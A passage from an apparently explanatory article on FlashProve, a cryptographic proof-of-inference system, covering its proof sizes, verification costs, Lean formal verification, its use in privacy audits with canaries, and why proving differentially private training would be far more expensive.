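| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
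| Overhead per GPU compared with ordinary inference | about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

At these rates, an auditor who tested 5,000 canaries of 1,024 tokens each would download about 94 GB of proofs and spend about a day checking them. The provider would need about 13 hours on one GPU to produce them.

The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound, meaning that a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The program that generates the proofs is not formally verified. A bug there should not make a sound verifier accept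 a false answer, but it could expose information about the weights.

In a privacy audit, the proofs would stop a provider from answering the auditor with one model and its customers with another, as long as the customers check their proofs too. If the auditor found that the model had memorised too many canaries, the proofs would also let anyone verify that the answers showing this came from the committed model.

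None of this is evidence that the provider trained the model privately, because the commitment fixes only the finished weights. A provider could train without any privacy protection, commit to the resulting weights and supply a valid proof with every answer.

A proof of inference would be more useful combined with a proof of training. If the training proof ended with a commitment to the final weights, and each API answer came with a proof for the same commitment, a customer could trace the answer back to a differentially private training run. The training proof would take far more computation than the inference proof. FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second corresponds to about 4 × 10¹² arithmetic operations per second on one GPU. At that rate, proving VaultGemma's 3 × 10²³ operations would take roughly 2,500 years on one GPU, or three months on 10,000, not counting the time needed to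 prove the clipping and the noise.
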